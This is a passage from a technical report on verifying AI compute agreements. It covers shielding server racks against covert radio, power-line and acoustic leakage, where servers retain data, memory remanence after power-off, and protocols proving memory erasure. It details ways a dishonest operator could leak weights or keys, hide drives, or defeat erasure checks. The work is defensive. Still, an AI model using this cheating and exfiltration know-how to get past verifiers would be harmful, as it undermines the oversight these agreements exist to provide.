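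Engineers measure power ratios in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB is a factor of ten. Because the formula contains a logarithm, the first decibels of shielding reduce the maximum rate by a much smaller factor than later ones. In a band 1 GHz wide, cutting the SNR from 60 dB to 30 dB halves the maximum rate, from about 20 to 10 billion bits per second. Cutting it from −30 dB to −60 dB reduces the rate a thousandfold, from about 1.4 million to 1,400 bits per second.

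MIRI calculates that limiting a 1 GHz band to 1,000 bits per second requires log₂(1 + SNR) to equal one millionth. The SNR is then about 0.0000007, or −62 dB, so the signal must be roughly one and a half million times weaker than the noise. For comparison, MIRI notes that some enclosures built to NSA 94-106, an American specification for shielded rooms, weaken radio signals between 100 MHz and 10 GHz by 100 dB.

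The two figures measure different things, so the 38 dB between them is not a safety margin. Attenuation compares the signal with and without the wall, while the SNR also depends on the transmitter's power and the noise outside. Suppose a hidden transmitter emits one milliwatt, roughly as much as a weak Bluetooth device. Behind 100 dB of shielding, 10⁻¹³ watts remain. The unavoidable thermal noise in a 1 GHz band at room temperature is about 4 × 10⁻¹² watts, so the SNR is 0.025, or −16 dB. An ideal receiver that caught all the remaining signal at the outer wall could still collect about 36 million bits per second. With simple antennas and ten metres of empty space between the wall and the receiver, the limit falls to a few hundred bits per second. A shield therefore needs guarded space around it, or sensors inside that force a cheat to transmit at much lower power.

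MIRI combines the defences in one bound:

SNR ≤ P × a / J

P is the strongest signal a cheat can send without inspectors or sensors noticing, a is the fraction that gets through the shielding, and J is the power of the jamming. The bound works well for a receiver hidden in a neighbouring group of racks, where the local jammer is at full strength and the walls have weakened the signal. It is too optimistic for a receiver outside the building, because MIRI puts the jammers inside the enclosures, where the wall weakens the jamming along with the signal. A thicker wall therefore does not reduce the signal relative to the jamming, and it helps only once the jamming has dropped below the natural noise outside.

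### What TEMPEST and ICD 705 require

American rules for secure rooms come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which covers walls, doors, locks, alarms and soundproofing as well as emissions. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) calls for a certified TEMPEST specialist to review the building plans and decide whether the room needs countermeasures. If so, designers should include them from the start as far as practicable. The walls must have few openings, electricity should enter at a single point, and metal pipes may need grounding or a non-conducting section.

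The 2020 rules required radio shielding for a room only if it housed electronic equipment whose signals would otherwise be too strong at the edge of the surrounding area that the room's occupants could inspect. This makes sense for an agency that controls the land around its own building. But at a monitored cluster, the suspect controls the land and can put a receiver right next to the wall, so distance helps the verifier only if its own guards or cameras watch that land.

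A 2025 update to ICD 705 made the rules stricter by requiring operators to build radio shielding into the walls, ceilings and doors (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, *Leasing SCIF Space*, 2025). Ordinary datacenters have no comparable duty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that, outside classified settings, current standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions.

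A room built with ICD 705 walls can leak far more radio energy than one built to NSA 94-106. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, an article in *In Compliance* magazine, compares measurements from one room of each kind. The average difference in shielding was at least 55 dB, a factor of more than 300,000 in power, and the largest was up to 80 dB. The room with ICD 705 walls had windows, and its owner had asked for only 10 to 30 dB of shielding, but it also had shielded doors and filters that the older rules did not always require.

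Much of the difference comes from ordinary building work. In the usual ICD 705 wall, the shielding foil lies between two layers of board, and the screws holding the outer layer pierce it. Plumbers and electricians may drive hundreds of threaded rods through a shielded ceiling to hang pipes and ducts. Any unfiltered cable can carry signals out, even if it enters through a concrete floor. No door on the market combined the soundproofing of a secure room with the radio shielding of NSA 94-106, so builders had to install two doors, one behind the other.

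### Measuring a shield on site

*Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (NSA 94-106, 1994), from the American signals-intelligence agency, requires the contractor to test the finished room under the supervision of a government representative. Where possible, the testers put a transmitter inside and a receiver outside. At low frequencies, the two antennas face each other through the wall, separated by 61 centimetres plus the wall's thickness. From 100 MHz to 10 GHz, the transmitter is at least six metres from the wall if there is room, and the receiver is close to the wall on the other side.

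The testers check around the entire door frame and at the air ducts, the filters and every joint they can reach. They take at least one measurement for every 180 square feet of surface (about 17 square metres), including the floor and ceiling. The lowest attenuation measured counts as the attenuation of the whole room, which is sensible because an attacker would look for the weakest spot. Power filters must run at full load for ten hours before they are tested, and the power isolation must reach 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz.

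A rival could repeat most of this with its own instruments, without trusting the builder. However, the specification only covers frequencies up to 10 GHz, and a verifier worried about purpose-built transmitters would have to test higher frequencies as well. The result also no longer holds if someone props a door open or drills a hole. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a guide for American military construction, lists a final test with the enclosure in service, after separate tests of the welds and seams. An agreement would need to require that such a test be repeated regularly or that instruments be left in place.

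AI racks are difficult to shield this well because they need so much power and cooling. ETS-Lindgren (2026) sells a shielded rack with two 16-ampere power filters, which together could pass about seven kilowatts at European mains voltage. A modern AI rack can draw more than a hundred kilowatts. Every extra cable, air duct and water pipe is another opening to treat, so MIRI proposes cheaper enclosures with weaker shielding, backed up by other defences.

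### Whether a few kilobits per second are tolerable

Limiting covert traffic to the few kilobits per second that MIRI would tolerate is much easier than stopping it altogether, and still leaves a large margin against secret training runs. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a group of racks could take part in training spread over several sites with a connection of about 500 million bits per second, which is 100,000 times the 5,000 bits per second in MIRI's example.

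Other secrets are much smaller than a model.

| What leaves | Size in bits | Time at 5,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 | A twentieth of a second |
| A 5,000-word research memo | About 240,000 | 48 seconds |
| Ten megabytes of source code | 80 million | Four and a half hours |
| The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at one byte each | 560 billion | Three and a half years |

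The 256-bit decryption key may be as valuable as the weights, because a thief who already has a stolen drive with an encrypted copy of the model needs only the key to decrypt it.

Generated text also needs little bandwidth. At about 18 bits per token, the same channel carries roughly 280 tokens per second, or 24 million a day. An eight-rack unit with 576 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, generates about 4,000 times as much. The prover could not run a large secret chat service through such a channel, but it could have the unit work on a research problem all day and send out only the conclusions. If the agreement forbids that kind of use, a limit of a few kilobits per second does little to prevent it.

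The limit must also apply to the whole site. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has about 174 such units. If each leaked 5,000 bits per second and all the signals reached receivers outside the building, the total would be around 870,000 bits per second. Weights that would take years to leak from one unit could then leak within eight days, with each unit sending a different piece.

Even the slow channels that MIRI leaves unaddressed are too fast for an audit facility, where a few bits may matter. MIRI cites an experiment in which a magnetic signal carried 40 bits per second through a metal cage to a receiver 1.5 metres away, which amounts to 144 kilobytes over an eight-hour session. The prover would have to keep people and equipment several metres from the racks, which is feasible for a single small room.

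### A layered defence and its cost

In MIRI's example, the verifier puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with more metal between the racks. Air, water and cables pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends. Jammers inside fill the relevant radio bands with random noise, and the verifier uses an antenna to check for unexpected signals. To detect them despite the jamming, the verifier can switch the jammers off for brief, unpredictable moments. It can also subtract the noise, since it knows exactly what the jammers sent. Ordinary radios have suppressed their own noise by 39 dB this way.

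Sound in solids is easier to stop, because an air gap and soft supports interrupt its path. For the cooling water, MIRI suggests a transparent tank in which the water falls through air. This breaks the column of water that could carry sound, and would expose a fibre hidden in the pipe. A tempered glass plate under each rack shatters if anyone drills up from a tunnel. Devices at the boundary can receive and retransmit the light in permitted fibres, so no light from the prover's equipment gets out. The gateway handles timing and packet headers. Inspectors also search servers for hidden hardware.

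Power cables are harder to secure because a filter has to let the mains current through. Commercial TEMPEST filters also typically leave a band of several kilohertz open. MIRI calculates that with a 10 kHz band on each of the 64 power cables in a unit, 640,000 bits per second could leave if signal and noise were equally strong, and 4.3 million if the signal were a hundred times stronger than the noise. Filters that blocked everything above 1 kHz would still allow a tenth of those rates. MIRI would therefore add noise to each cable, which it expects to cut the rate to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, the cables would still use 3,200 bits per second of the allowance.

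MIRI estimates the parts at $35,000 to $150,000 per eight-rack unit, about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. Most of the uncertainty comes from the power filters, which manufacturers now make largely by hand and to order. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. Each inspection that takes apart a sample of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

All of this is based on a three-week desk study. Nobody has built a prototype, and MIRI expects that the parties to an agreement would want to build and attack one before relying on it. The prover may also object to the sensors, because an antenna that can detect a hidden transmitter can also pick up accidental emissions from the servers. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier could give such sensors hidden spying functions, and suggest that the prover physically limit what the sensors can send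 out.

### Retrofit or build in advance

MIRI expects that operators could add these defences to existing datacenters quickly, but Thiergart and colleagues write in their SL5 draft that the capabilities it covers "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". The draft requires ICD 705 construction with TEMPEST measures, and racks that meet NSA 94-106 for the machines that handle the most sensitive models. The SL5 task force wants AI companies to be able to switch to this level of security within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the buildings already exist.

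Much of the disagreement comes from what each side is trying to prevent. The SL5 draft is meant to protect keys and research ideas as well as weights, against operations that may have up to $1 billion, years to work and the equivalent of 1,000 experts. A single short leak can do serious damage, and the thief may not care about being discovered afterwards. MIRI's verifier is only meant to deter a covert adversary from forbidden computing, so it can accept weaker walls and add sensors over time.

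The threat models do not fully explain why MIRI's defence is cheaper, however. MIRI's prover owns the building and can hide equipment in it before the first inspector arrives, whereas the SL5 attacker has to break in. Only tests on real equipment can show whether the cheaper defence is good enough.

Experience with secure offices supports the SL5 view. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) reports that a January 2025 memorandum gave American facilities until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705. Stolley and colleagues expect that many existing rooms, perhaps most, will need a complete rebuild, and that retrofitting may cost more than starting again. Accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months. DAVIS Construction (2025) advises builders to allow extra time for materials, testing and repairs in case the shielding fails.

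These offices are an imperfect comparison because their shielding has to go into the walls of a building, while MIRI's enclosure stands around the racks on an existing floor. Even high-performance shields often come as modular panels, according to In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, so the shielding could probably be installed fairly quickly. Power filters and trained guards would take longer. MIRI suggests starting with the power lines and with radio leakage from standard parts, then adding the rest as production grows. The SL5 draft leaves open whether shielded racks need the full NSA 94-106 attenuation or could meet a reduced specification.

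An audit facility is small enough to build properly in advance. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the cost of accredited secure space at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. At that price, a 100-square-metre room would cost about $0.4 million to $1.1 million, compared with $12 million for three racks at the price MIRI assumes. Shielding to NSA 94-106 would probably add to the cost of the room.

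## No retained data: where a server keeps information

To support the claim of no retention, operators often say that their machines have no persistent storage, which can mean several things.

Taken literally, "no persistent storage" means that no component keeps any information once the power is off. Ordinary servers can't meet this definition because they need a start-up program stored on a flash chip to switch on. A usable definition must specify a waiting time T, a size S and a level of effort E. A facility has no persistent storage if, after its machines have been without power for time T, all the devices that were inside the boundary together hold fewer than S bits that depend on the confidential data and could be recovered with effort E.

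The level of effort makes a large difference. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a draft of the main American guide to erasing data, distinguishes someone who reads a device through its normal connector from someone with a state-of-the-art laboratory. It assumes a state can have such a laboratory, so a relying party that fears a rival state has to set E at that level.

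### Four versions of the claim

Operators use the phrase for at least four arrangements, and each asks the relying party to believe something different.

| Arrangement | What the relying party has to believe |
|---|---|
| No drives fitted | Nobody has hidden a drive, and the remaining chips hold too little to matter |
| Drives fitted but write-protected | Neither the server's software nor the drive's own firmware can lift the protection |
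| Drives encrypted, with the key only in volatile memory | The machine encrypted everything before writing it, and no copy of the key exists |
| Drives wiped after use | The operator really ran the wipe, and it reached every memory cell |

An inspector can check much of the first version by opening the case. Write protection is harder to judge because firmware often enforces it, and an operator who controls the firmware can switch it off. A write-once optical disc would be more convincing.

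Destroying the key to an encrypted drive makes the whole drive unreadable in a fraction of a second. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on this if sensitive data was on the drive before encryption began, or if copies of the key may exist elsewhere. A rival would find it very hard to rule out such copies, because a key is only 32 bytes long and an operator whose software handles it can copy it anywhere.

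A wipe can miss data because flash drives contain spare cells that the user cannot address. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, a drive with 1,024 GB of flash offers the user only 900 GB. The other 124 GB could hold a 70-billion-parameter model with room to spare. Dedicated erase commands can reach the spare cells, but only if the manufacturer implemented them properly. (There are also protocols by which a machine can prove that it has overwritten its memory.)

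### One server, part by part

The drives have by far the largest capacity. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight accelerators, has two 1.92-terabyte drives just for the operating system. Each could hold three copies of everything in the accelerators' combined 640 GB of memory.

The table lists the smaller memories. Most of the figures come from Dell's *Statement of Volatility* (2021) for the PowerEdge XE8545, a server built for AI accelerators. The accelerator figure is from NVIDIA's specifications for one version of its H100. The last three rows give rough typical values.

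| Part | Memory that survives without power |
|---|---|
| Boot firmware | 32 MB |
| Management controller | 8 GB, plus 4 MB |
| Storage controller card | 8 GB, plus 16 MB |
| Built-in network chip | 8 MB |
| Accelerator firmware | 1 MB each |
| Front panel, with a copy of the event log | 4 MB |
| Security chip (TPM), which stores encryption keys | 128 bytes |
| Power supplies | 32–128 KB per controller chip |
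| Network switches | Several gigabytes or more |
| Optical modules in the network cables | Kilobytes, plus firmware |
| Cooling and rack-power controllers | Kilobytes to gigabytes |

Some programmable network cards also have tens of gigabytes of flash, because they run an operating system of their own.

The chips in Dell's server hold about 16 GB in total, nearly all of it in the management controller and the storage card. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 70 GB, so it would not fit on one server but might fit across five or six. A diskless server can omit the storage card, which halves the capacity. But a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight to a server, would still have 12,500 management controllers, which could hold 100 terabytes in total at 8 GB each.

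Without the two 8 GB chips, each server has roughly 100 MB of storage left, so a thief would need about 700 servers to store the same model. But 100 MB is plenty for other secrets. The security chip's 128 bytes can hold four 256-bit encryption keys, and a 64 KB power-supply chip can hold two 5,000-word research memos if the thief can overwrite its firmware.

The threshold S therefore has to depend on the secret. If the parties only care about the weights of a large model, S can be several gigabytes for the whole facility, and counting the chips may be enough to show that the claim holds. If they care about keys or findings, S has to be below 256 bits. Every server can store more than that, so the relying party needs evidence of what each chip contains, or an agreement that the chips never leave the site intact. The same is true for an audit facility with a leakage budget of a few bits.

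### Memory that outlasts the power

Volatile memory takes some time to lose its data. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the memory controller restores the charge, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Most cells can hold their data much longer than that, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023).

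In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues measured how much data an attacker could recover from a computer's memory after the power was cut. They filled the memory of computers from 1999 to 2007 with a known pattern, cut the power, waited and read the memory back. Completely decayed memory differs from the pattern in about half its bits, as random data would. At normal operating temperatures, complete decay took from about 2.5 to 35 seconds, depending on the machine.

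Cooling greatly lengthened these times. The researchers cooled the chips to about −50 °C by spraying them with upside-down cans of compressed air, and typically found that fewer than 1 per cent of the bits had changed after ten minutes. A module kept in liquid nitrogen for an hour lost only 0.17 per cent. An attacker could therefore move a cold module to another computer and read it. A key can be recovered despite some errors because programs usually also keep values calculated from it in memory. With a tenth of the bits wrong, the researchers could still reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key of a common type within seconds.

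More recent memory seems to decay faster. For *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), the firmware company 3mdeb tested twelve consumer modules at about 18 °C. The three desktop modules of the newest type, DDR5, had lost all their data by the time the power came back, and most of the others lost theirs within a few seconds. One 4 GB module of the older DDR4 type took two minutes, although an 8 GB module from the same product line lost its data almost at once. 3mdeb ran each series only once. Its *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) recommends waiting two minutes before leaving a computer unattended.

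These tests leave the question open for AI servers, which use error-correcting memory. 3mdeb could not get a usable result from such memory because the firmware overwrites it at start-up. Overwriting gives some protection, but not against an attacker who moves the modules to a machine that skips this step. High-bandwidth memory is built into the accelerator's package, so an attacker cannot simply unplug it, but neither group measured how long it keeps data. Many processors also scramble what they write to DRAM, but Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues, in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017), found that the scrambling in one generation of Intel chips did not stop cold boot attacks. Properly encrypting the memory would be a better defence.

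The parties also have to agree on what "off" means. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes attacks on graphics processors that kept data in memory after a program ended, and even after the processor was reset. If staff shut a server down but leave it plugged in, its management controller stays on, along with 64 MB of working memory in the Dell machine. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes an attack on memory inside the processor chip that works because different parts of a chip have separate power supplies. The relying party should therefore watch the operator unplug each machine and remove any backup batteries, and keep watching during the wait to make sure nobody cools or takes the memory.

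### Running without disks

A server without drives loads its software over the network every time it starts. Most use the Preboot Execution Environment (PXE). The server's firmware requests an address and the name of a start-up file from the local network. A boot server replies, and the machine downloads a small loader, which fetches the operating system and unpacks it into DRAM. The machine then uses part of its DRAM as a disk for temporary files and logs.

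AI servers have plenty of memory to hold an operating system, which takes up a few gigabytes at most. The server maker GIGABYTE lists 37 terabytes of memory in a rack with 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra accelerators.

The boot server still needs the operating system on a disk, and another machine or drive has to supply the model's weights. If these devices are inside the boundary, the claim has to cover them too. In an audit facility, the boot server could start from a write-once disc, and the prover could bring the weights on a drive that it destroys afterwards.

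Whoever controls the boot server also controls what the other machines run. In one of their attacks, Halderman and colleagues used PXE, a standard for booting over a network, to load a 9-kilobyte program onto a target computer. The program did nothing but send the contents of the computer's memory to the attacker.

Diskless operation suits an audit or a short evaluation better than a long training run. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model, so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A cluster could keep its checkpoints in the memory of neighbouring servers, but a power cut to the whole building would erase them. A monitored cluster also needs its traffic archive, so the site would still retain some data.

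### The manufacturer's letter

Buyers who need to know where a product can store data ask the manufacturer for a letter of volatility, also called a statement or certificate of volatility. The *Certificate of Volatility* is a blank form on which vendors state the type, size and function of each memory, whether the user can modify it, and how to clear it. *Letters of Volatility* from NI, which makes measuring instruments, also state whether a memory has a backup battery. NI warns that its clearing instructions may not be enough for some devices.

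Dell's statement for the XE8545 is useful because it lists two parts that could retain data. The first is an 8 GB flash chip on the storage card, which saves the card's cache when the power fails. Cutting the power to clear the machine can therefore copy data into permanent memory. An inspector who read this would have the card removed before the session. The second is a USB drive inside the case, which the operating system can write to and which has no write protection. The statement gives its size only as "varies".

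Other entries need more care. One column records whether user programs or the operating system can write to each memory "during normal operation". Dell answers no for the management controller's 8 GB chip, because the controller's own firmware protects it. That reassures a customer who worries about stray files, but a relying party that distrusts the operator needs to know whether any software could write there, including replacement firmware installed by the operator.

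The XE8545 statement also leaves out components that the customer chooses and has no entries for the accelerators. It gives no instructions for clearing memory, although Dell's statement for another server, the XR11, has a column for them. For the older T430, Dell describes the memory attached to the network chip as "Not user clearable". The XE8545 statement also appears to contain mistakes. It lists the main boot flash and the recovery copy at the same position on the circuit board, and it seems to swap the memory types of two other entries.

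Manufacturers issue letters of volatility, and the process does not require anyone else to check them. The blank certificate ends with the name and telephone number of a vendor representative and has no space for an independent examiner. Chandramouli and Hibbard also caution that vendors describe volatility differently, so their statements are hard to compare. A rival could use the letter as a checklist when taking apart a sample machine, but the letter is not proof that the machine contains nothing beyond what is listed.

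### What the sanitization rules require

NIST published the final version of Chandramouli and Hibbard's guide in September 2025 as the second revision of Special Publication 800-88, replacing a version from 2014. The guide divides sanitization into three methods. Clearing erases a device through its normal interface, for example by overwriting it, and protects only against simple recovery. Purging puts the data beyond the reach of a state-of-the-art laboratory while leaving the device potentially reusable. Destroying the device gives the same protection but makes it unusable.

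The draft counts volatile memory as storage, but advises organisations to concentrate on non-volatile storage and does not specify a waiting time after power-off. It warns that overwriting flash can miss old data, and that demagnetising, which works on some hard disks, should never be the only method used on flash. According to NIST's announcement of the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the new revision leaves most technical instructions to the industry standard IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or a standard the organisation approves.

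NIST's approach to checking is of limited use between rivals, because a device with firmware designed to deceive could report a successful purge and keep all its data. Under the NIST draft, staff confirm that the tool reported success and look for errors after a software purge, but they don't have to read the device back unless their organisation requires it. This is sensible for an agency with thousands of drives from reputable suppliers.

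NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), issued on 19 February as Policy Manual 9-12, is much stricter. It covers equipment that NSA and its contractors dispose of or recycle. It accepts removing power as a sanitization method only for DRAM, SRAM (the fast memory inside processors) and programmable chips with volatile memory. Staff must take out any backup batteries and leave the device without power for at least an hour. They must grind flash to small particles in an approved machine or burn it at more than 500 °C, unless NSA's list of evaluated products gives another method. The manual does not list software erasure as a method for flash.

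Leaving a server off for an hour gives its memory thirty times as long to lose its data as the slowest module in 3mdeb's tests needed. But memory in liquid nitrogen kept nearly all its data for an hour in a 2008 test, so the wait only works if someone watches the machine to make sure nobody cools the memory.

Under NSA's rule, the inspectors in the opening example could take home the memory modules from their servers but not the circuit boards with flash chips on them. Technicians could perhaps remove and destroy only the flash chips, but they might miss one. Leaving the machines on the company's site permanently would be simpler, but an audit facility's three racks cost about $12 million at MIRI's prices, and their owner may want to use them elsewhere.

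### Hard cases

Suppose someone trains a model on the confidential records during an audit. The original files are lost when the server powers off, but the model may have memorised parts of them. If the model is saved on a drive, an operator could truthfully say that no copy of the records remains. But the model would count as retained data, because the definition covers all information that depends on the data, including summaries, search indexes and statistics.

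A diskless server may send its logs to a monitoring server with a large disk. Error reports in those logs can include pieces of whatever a program was processing when it failed. If the monitoring server is inside the boundary, its disk counts towards S and the facility fails the test. If it is outside, the logs are an outgoing link, and the facility may fail the first claim instead. The operator can avoid both problems by keeping logs only in volatile memory, but would then lose the evidence of what went wrong. Even then, some hardware keeps its own logs, such as the copy in the Dell server's front panel.

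An undeclared drive invalidates the claim even if the operator wipes every declared one, because the definition covers every device that was inside the boundary. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte or more. The server's own list of drives might not include such a drive, because a server cannot list hardware that its main processor cannot detect, so only a physical search could rule one out. Dell's statement describes several of the memories on the storage card as undetectable by the main processor.

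The definition does not cover what staff remember, because nobody can wipe a person's memory. A person can memorise a 256-bit key, written as 64 letters and digits, with some effort, and can remember a single important finding without any. The parties can therefore only control what people see. If the screens in an audit facility show only the agreed verdict, staff who were never alone with the machines can leave with little more than that. Limiting what people see is harder when a fault needs diagnosing, because a technician may need to look at the data that the facility is meant to protect.

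## Proving that memory has been erased

A relying party that distrusts a machine's operator needs evidence that the machine has been erased, whereas a sanitization rule only describes how an honest owner should erase it. A proof of secure erasure provides some evidence. The relying party sends as much fresh random data as the machine can store, then checks that the machine holds all of it. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine with a capacity of n bits that holds n new random bits has no room for old data.

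This shows only that one device was full of noise at one moment. *Proving Erasure* (2019) points out that a server with ordinary, non-quantum storage can never prove that it kept no backup elsewhere, because copying leaves no trace. So the method is of little use unless the facility is also isolated.

### The first protocol

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced proofs of erasure as a way to clear malware from cheap wireless sensors. In the basic version, the checker sends n random bits, and the sensor writes them over all its memory and sends them back.

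To shorten the reply, the sensor can return a checksum of the noise instead. Perito and Tsudik use a checksum that needs a key, and the key is the last part of the noise. The sensor cannot start computing until all the noise has arrived, so it has to store it first. With an ordinary hash, a dishonest sensor could update the hash as the bits arrived and throw the bits away. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the noise took about 59 seconds and computing the fastest checksum took another 28.

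The protocol assumes that the sensor has a small read-only memory for the erasing program, that it gets no help from any other machine during the test, and that nobody has altered the hardware. Perito and Tsudik remark that no software check can work against an adversary who can alter the hardware.

### Generating the noise on the device

Sending enough noise over a network to fill a device is slow, so several later designs send only a short seed from which the device generates the noise. The device can then cheat by discarding part of the noise, keeping old data in that space, and recomputing the missing part if the checker asks for it. The noise therefore has to be slow to recompute.

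The usual solution is a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. The device computes a label for each point v with a hash function H:

label(v) = H(v, labels of all points with a link to v)

To recompute a label, the device needs the labels before it, which it may have to recompute from others further back. The designers choose a graph in which a device that discards some labels must compute a long chain of hashes to recover them, whichever labels it keeps.

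Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, describe a 2011 protocol of this kind that provably erases the whole memory, but the work grows with the square of the memory's size. Karvelas and Kiayias (2014), in *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure*, made the work almost proportional to the size, but their proof guarantees the erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory. Karame and Li (2015), in *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors*, went back to sending the noise and tried to reduce the time and energy that old sensors need.

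All these protocols fail if another machine can answer for the device. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) addresses this by timing the answers, since a distant machine would reply too late. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues found that this protocol has a weakness, because the device can delete data during the test once no later question can reach it. They designed three timed protocols and proved limits on the chance of successful cheating. In each of r rounds, the checker asks for one random block and measures how long the answer takes. If a fraction f of the blocks is missing, the device passes every round with a probability of about (1 − f)ʳ. For a device with 100 KB of memory and malware that needs 6 KB, 112 rounds reduce that probability to one in a thousand.

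Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols on small microcontrollers. The times below are for erasing 8 KB on the fastest chip.

| Protocol | Data sent to the device | Defence against outside help | Memory covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | As much as the memory holds | None | All, without a formal proof | 23.2 s |
| Karame and Li | As much as the memory holds | None | All, without a formal proof | 23.3 s |
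| 2011 seed protocol | Short seed | None | All | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | Short seed | None | 1/32 | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, noise sent | As much as the memory holds | Timing | 90 per cent, with 71 rounds | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, noise generated (faster version) | Short seed | Timing | 90 per cent, with 71 rounds | 7.2 s |

On two slower chips with a simpler radio link, sending the noise was among the fastest methods. The better approach depends on whether the device can receive noise faster than it can compute it, and the same comparison applies to AI servers.

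### Filling an AI cluster

Cankaya proposes the method for AI clusters as an optional addition to network taps. The machines fill all their accelerator and host memory with incompressible noise, and a device under the verifier's control queries random locations and times the answers. In a monitored cluster, this overwrite would destroy the working state of any hidden job that had not saved it elsewhere. Cankaya estimates that wiping a pod of a few hundred accelerators would take tens of minutes for the volatile memory and hours for the drives.

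These estimates draw on experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design. *Memory Wipes*, a post for the firm by samdorey, describes tests on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and on a server with NVIDIA H200 accelerators. Both tests use the graph method of Bursuc and colleagues. An ordinary operating system does not let a program write to all physical memory, so for the Pi the team built a stripped-down version of Linux with the erasing program inside its core. The program overwrote more than 1,900 MB of the Pi's 2 GB of memory and all of an attached solid-state drive.

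The graph method was slow for large memories because the device has to compute many labels that it never stores. For 130 GiB of memory, it would store 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each but compute 9.1 trillion, which would take 61 hours at the measured 40.9 million hashes per second. The team therefore split the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller graph, and processed many chunks at once.

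Each chunk must be large enough that a cheat cannot recompute a missing label before the deadline. The processor can compute 40,900 hashes in one millisecond, the deadline used here, so the team chose chains of at least 65,536. On that basis, samdorey estimates that wiping the volatile memory of a GB200 compute tray, an NVIDIA unit with four accelerators, would take 43 minutes. Trays can work in parallel, so a whole pod should take about as long. A daily wipe would take up 3 per cent of the cluster's working time, plus the time to reload its software and models.

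The safety margin is only a factor of 1.6. The steps in a chain must run in sequence, so a cheater would gain little from extra processors but might gain from a single faster one. For speed, the team also replaced the main processor's hash function with a non-cryptographic one. In samdorey's view it is random enough for this purpose, but a state would look for shortcuts.

Drives were much slower to fill, a problem that a diskless facility avoids. The team's 1 TB drive was advertised at 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB per second after about 12 GiB and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. By extrapolation, filling the 15 TB in a GB200 tray could take more than a day. That is probably an overestimate, because datacenter drives usually sustain higher speeds and several could be filled at once.

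### One rack in numbers

GIGABYTE lists a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra accelerators with 37 terabytes of volatile memory. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the relying party could fill that memory with noise in about 12 minutes. For a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and drives combined, samdorey gives a figure of two to three hours, assuming the drives can keep up. Sending the noise is therefore faster than generating it on the machines, but the relying party needs a source that can supply random data at 50 gigabytes per second.

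If a machine withholds a fraction f of its memory from the fill, the chance that r random queries expose it is 1 − (1 − f)ʳ, the same sampling formula used for challenges. The table applies this formula to 37 terabytes.

| What the machine keeps | Fraction withheld | Chance that 3,000 queries expose it | Queries needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-terabyte model | 2.7 per cent | Almost certain | 110 |
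| A 70-gigabyte model | 0.19 per cent | 99.7 per cent | 1,600 |
| Ten megabytes of source code | 0.00003 per cent | 0.08 per cent | 11 million |
| A 256-bit key | Less than a trillionth | Practically zero | Practically the whole memory |

At one query per millisecond, 3,000 queries take three seconds and 11 million take about three hours, so the method works well for finding a retained model but poorly for finding anything small. If the relying party sent the noise, it could have the machine send it all back, as in Perito and Tsudik's basic protocol. This would take another 12 minutes and check every location.

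For noise generated on the machine, the formula is somewhat optimistic. Bursuc and colleagues prove it only for a device that never guesses, and their bound for a device that can cheat in any way is weaker. With samdorey's settings, that bound gives no assurance against a device that withholds less than about an eighth of its memory (4.5 terabytes in this rack). This is a gap in the proof, not a known attack. The proof for noise sent by the relying party has a much smaller gap, about 0.4 per cent of the memory for blocks of the same size.

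### Help from the machine next door

If the relying party wipes one server at a time, a server can be programmed to send its old data to a neighbour, fill its own memory with noise, pass the test and take the data back. The technology news site VentureBeat gives a link speed of 1.8 terabytes per second for each accelerator in a Blackwell Ultra rack, so a 70-gigabyte model could move in less than a tenth of a second. To prevent this, the memory of all the servers must be full at the same time, or someone must unplug the cables between them.

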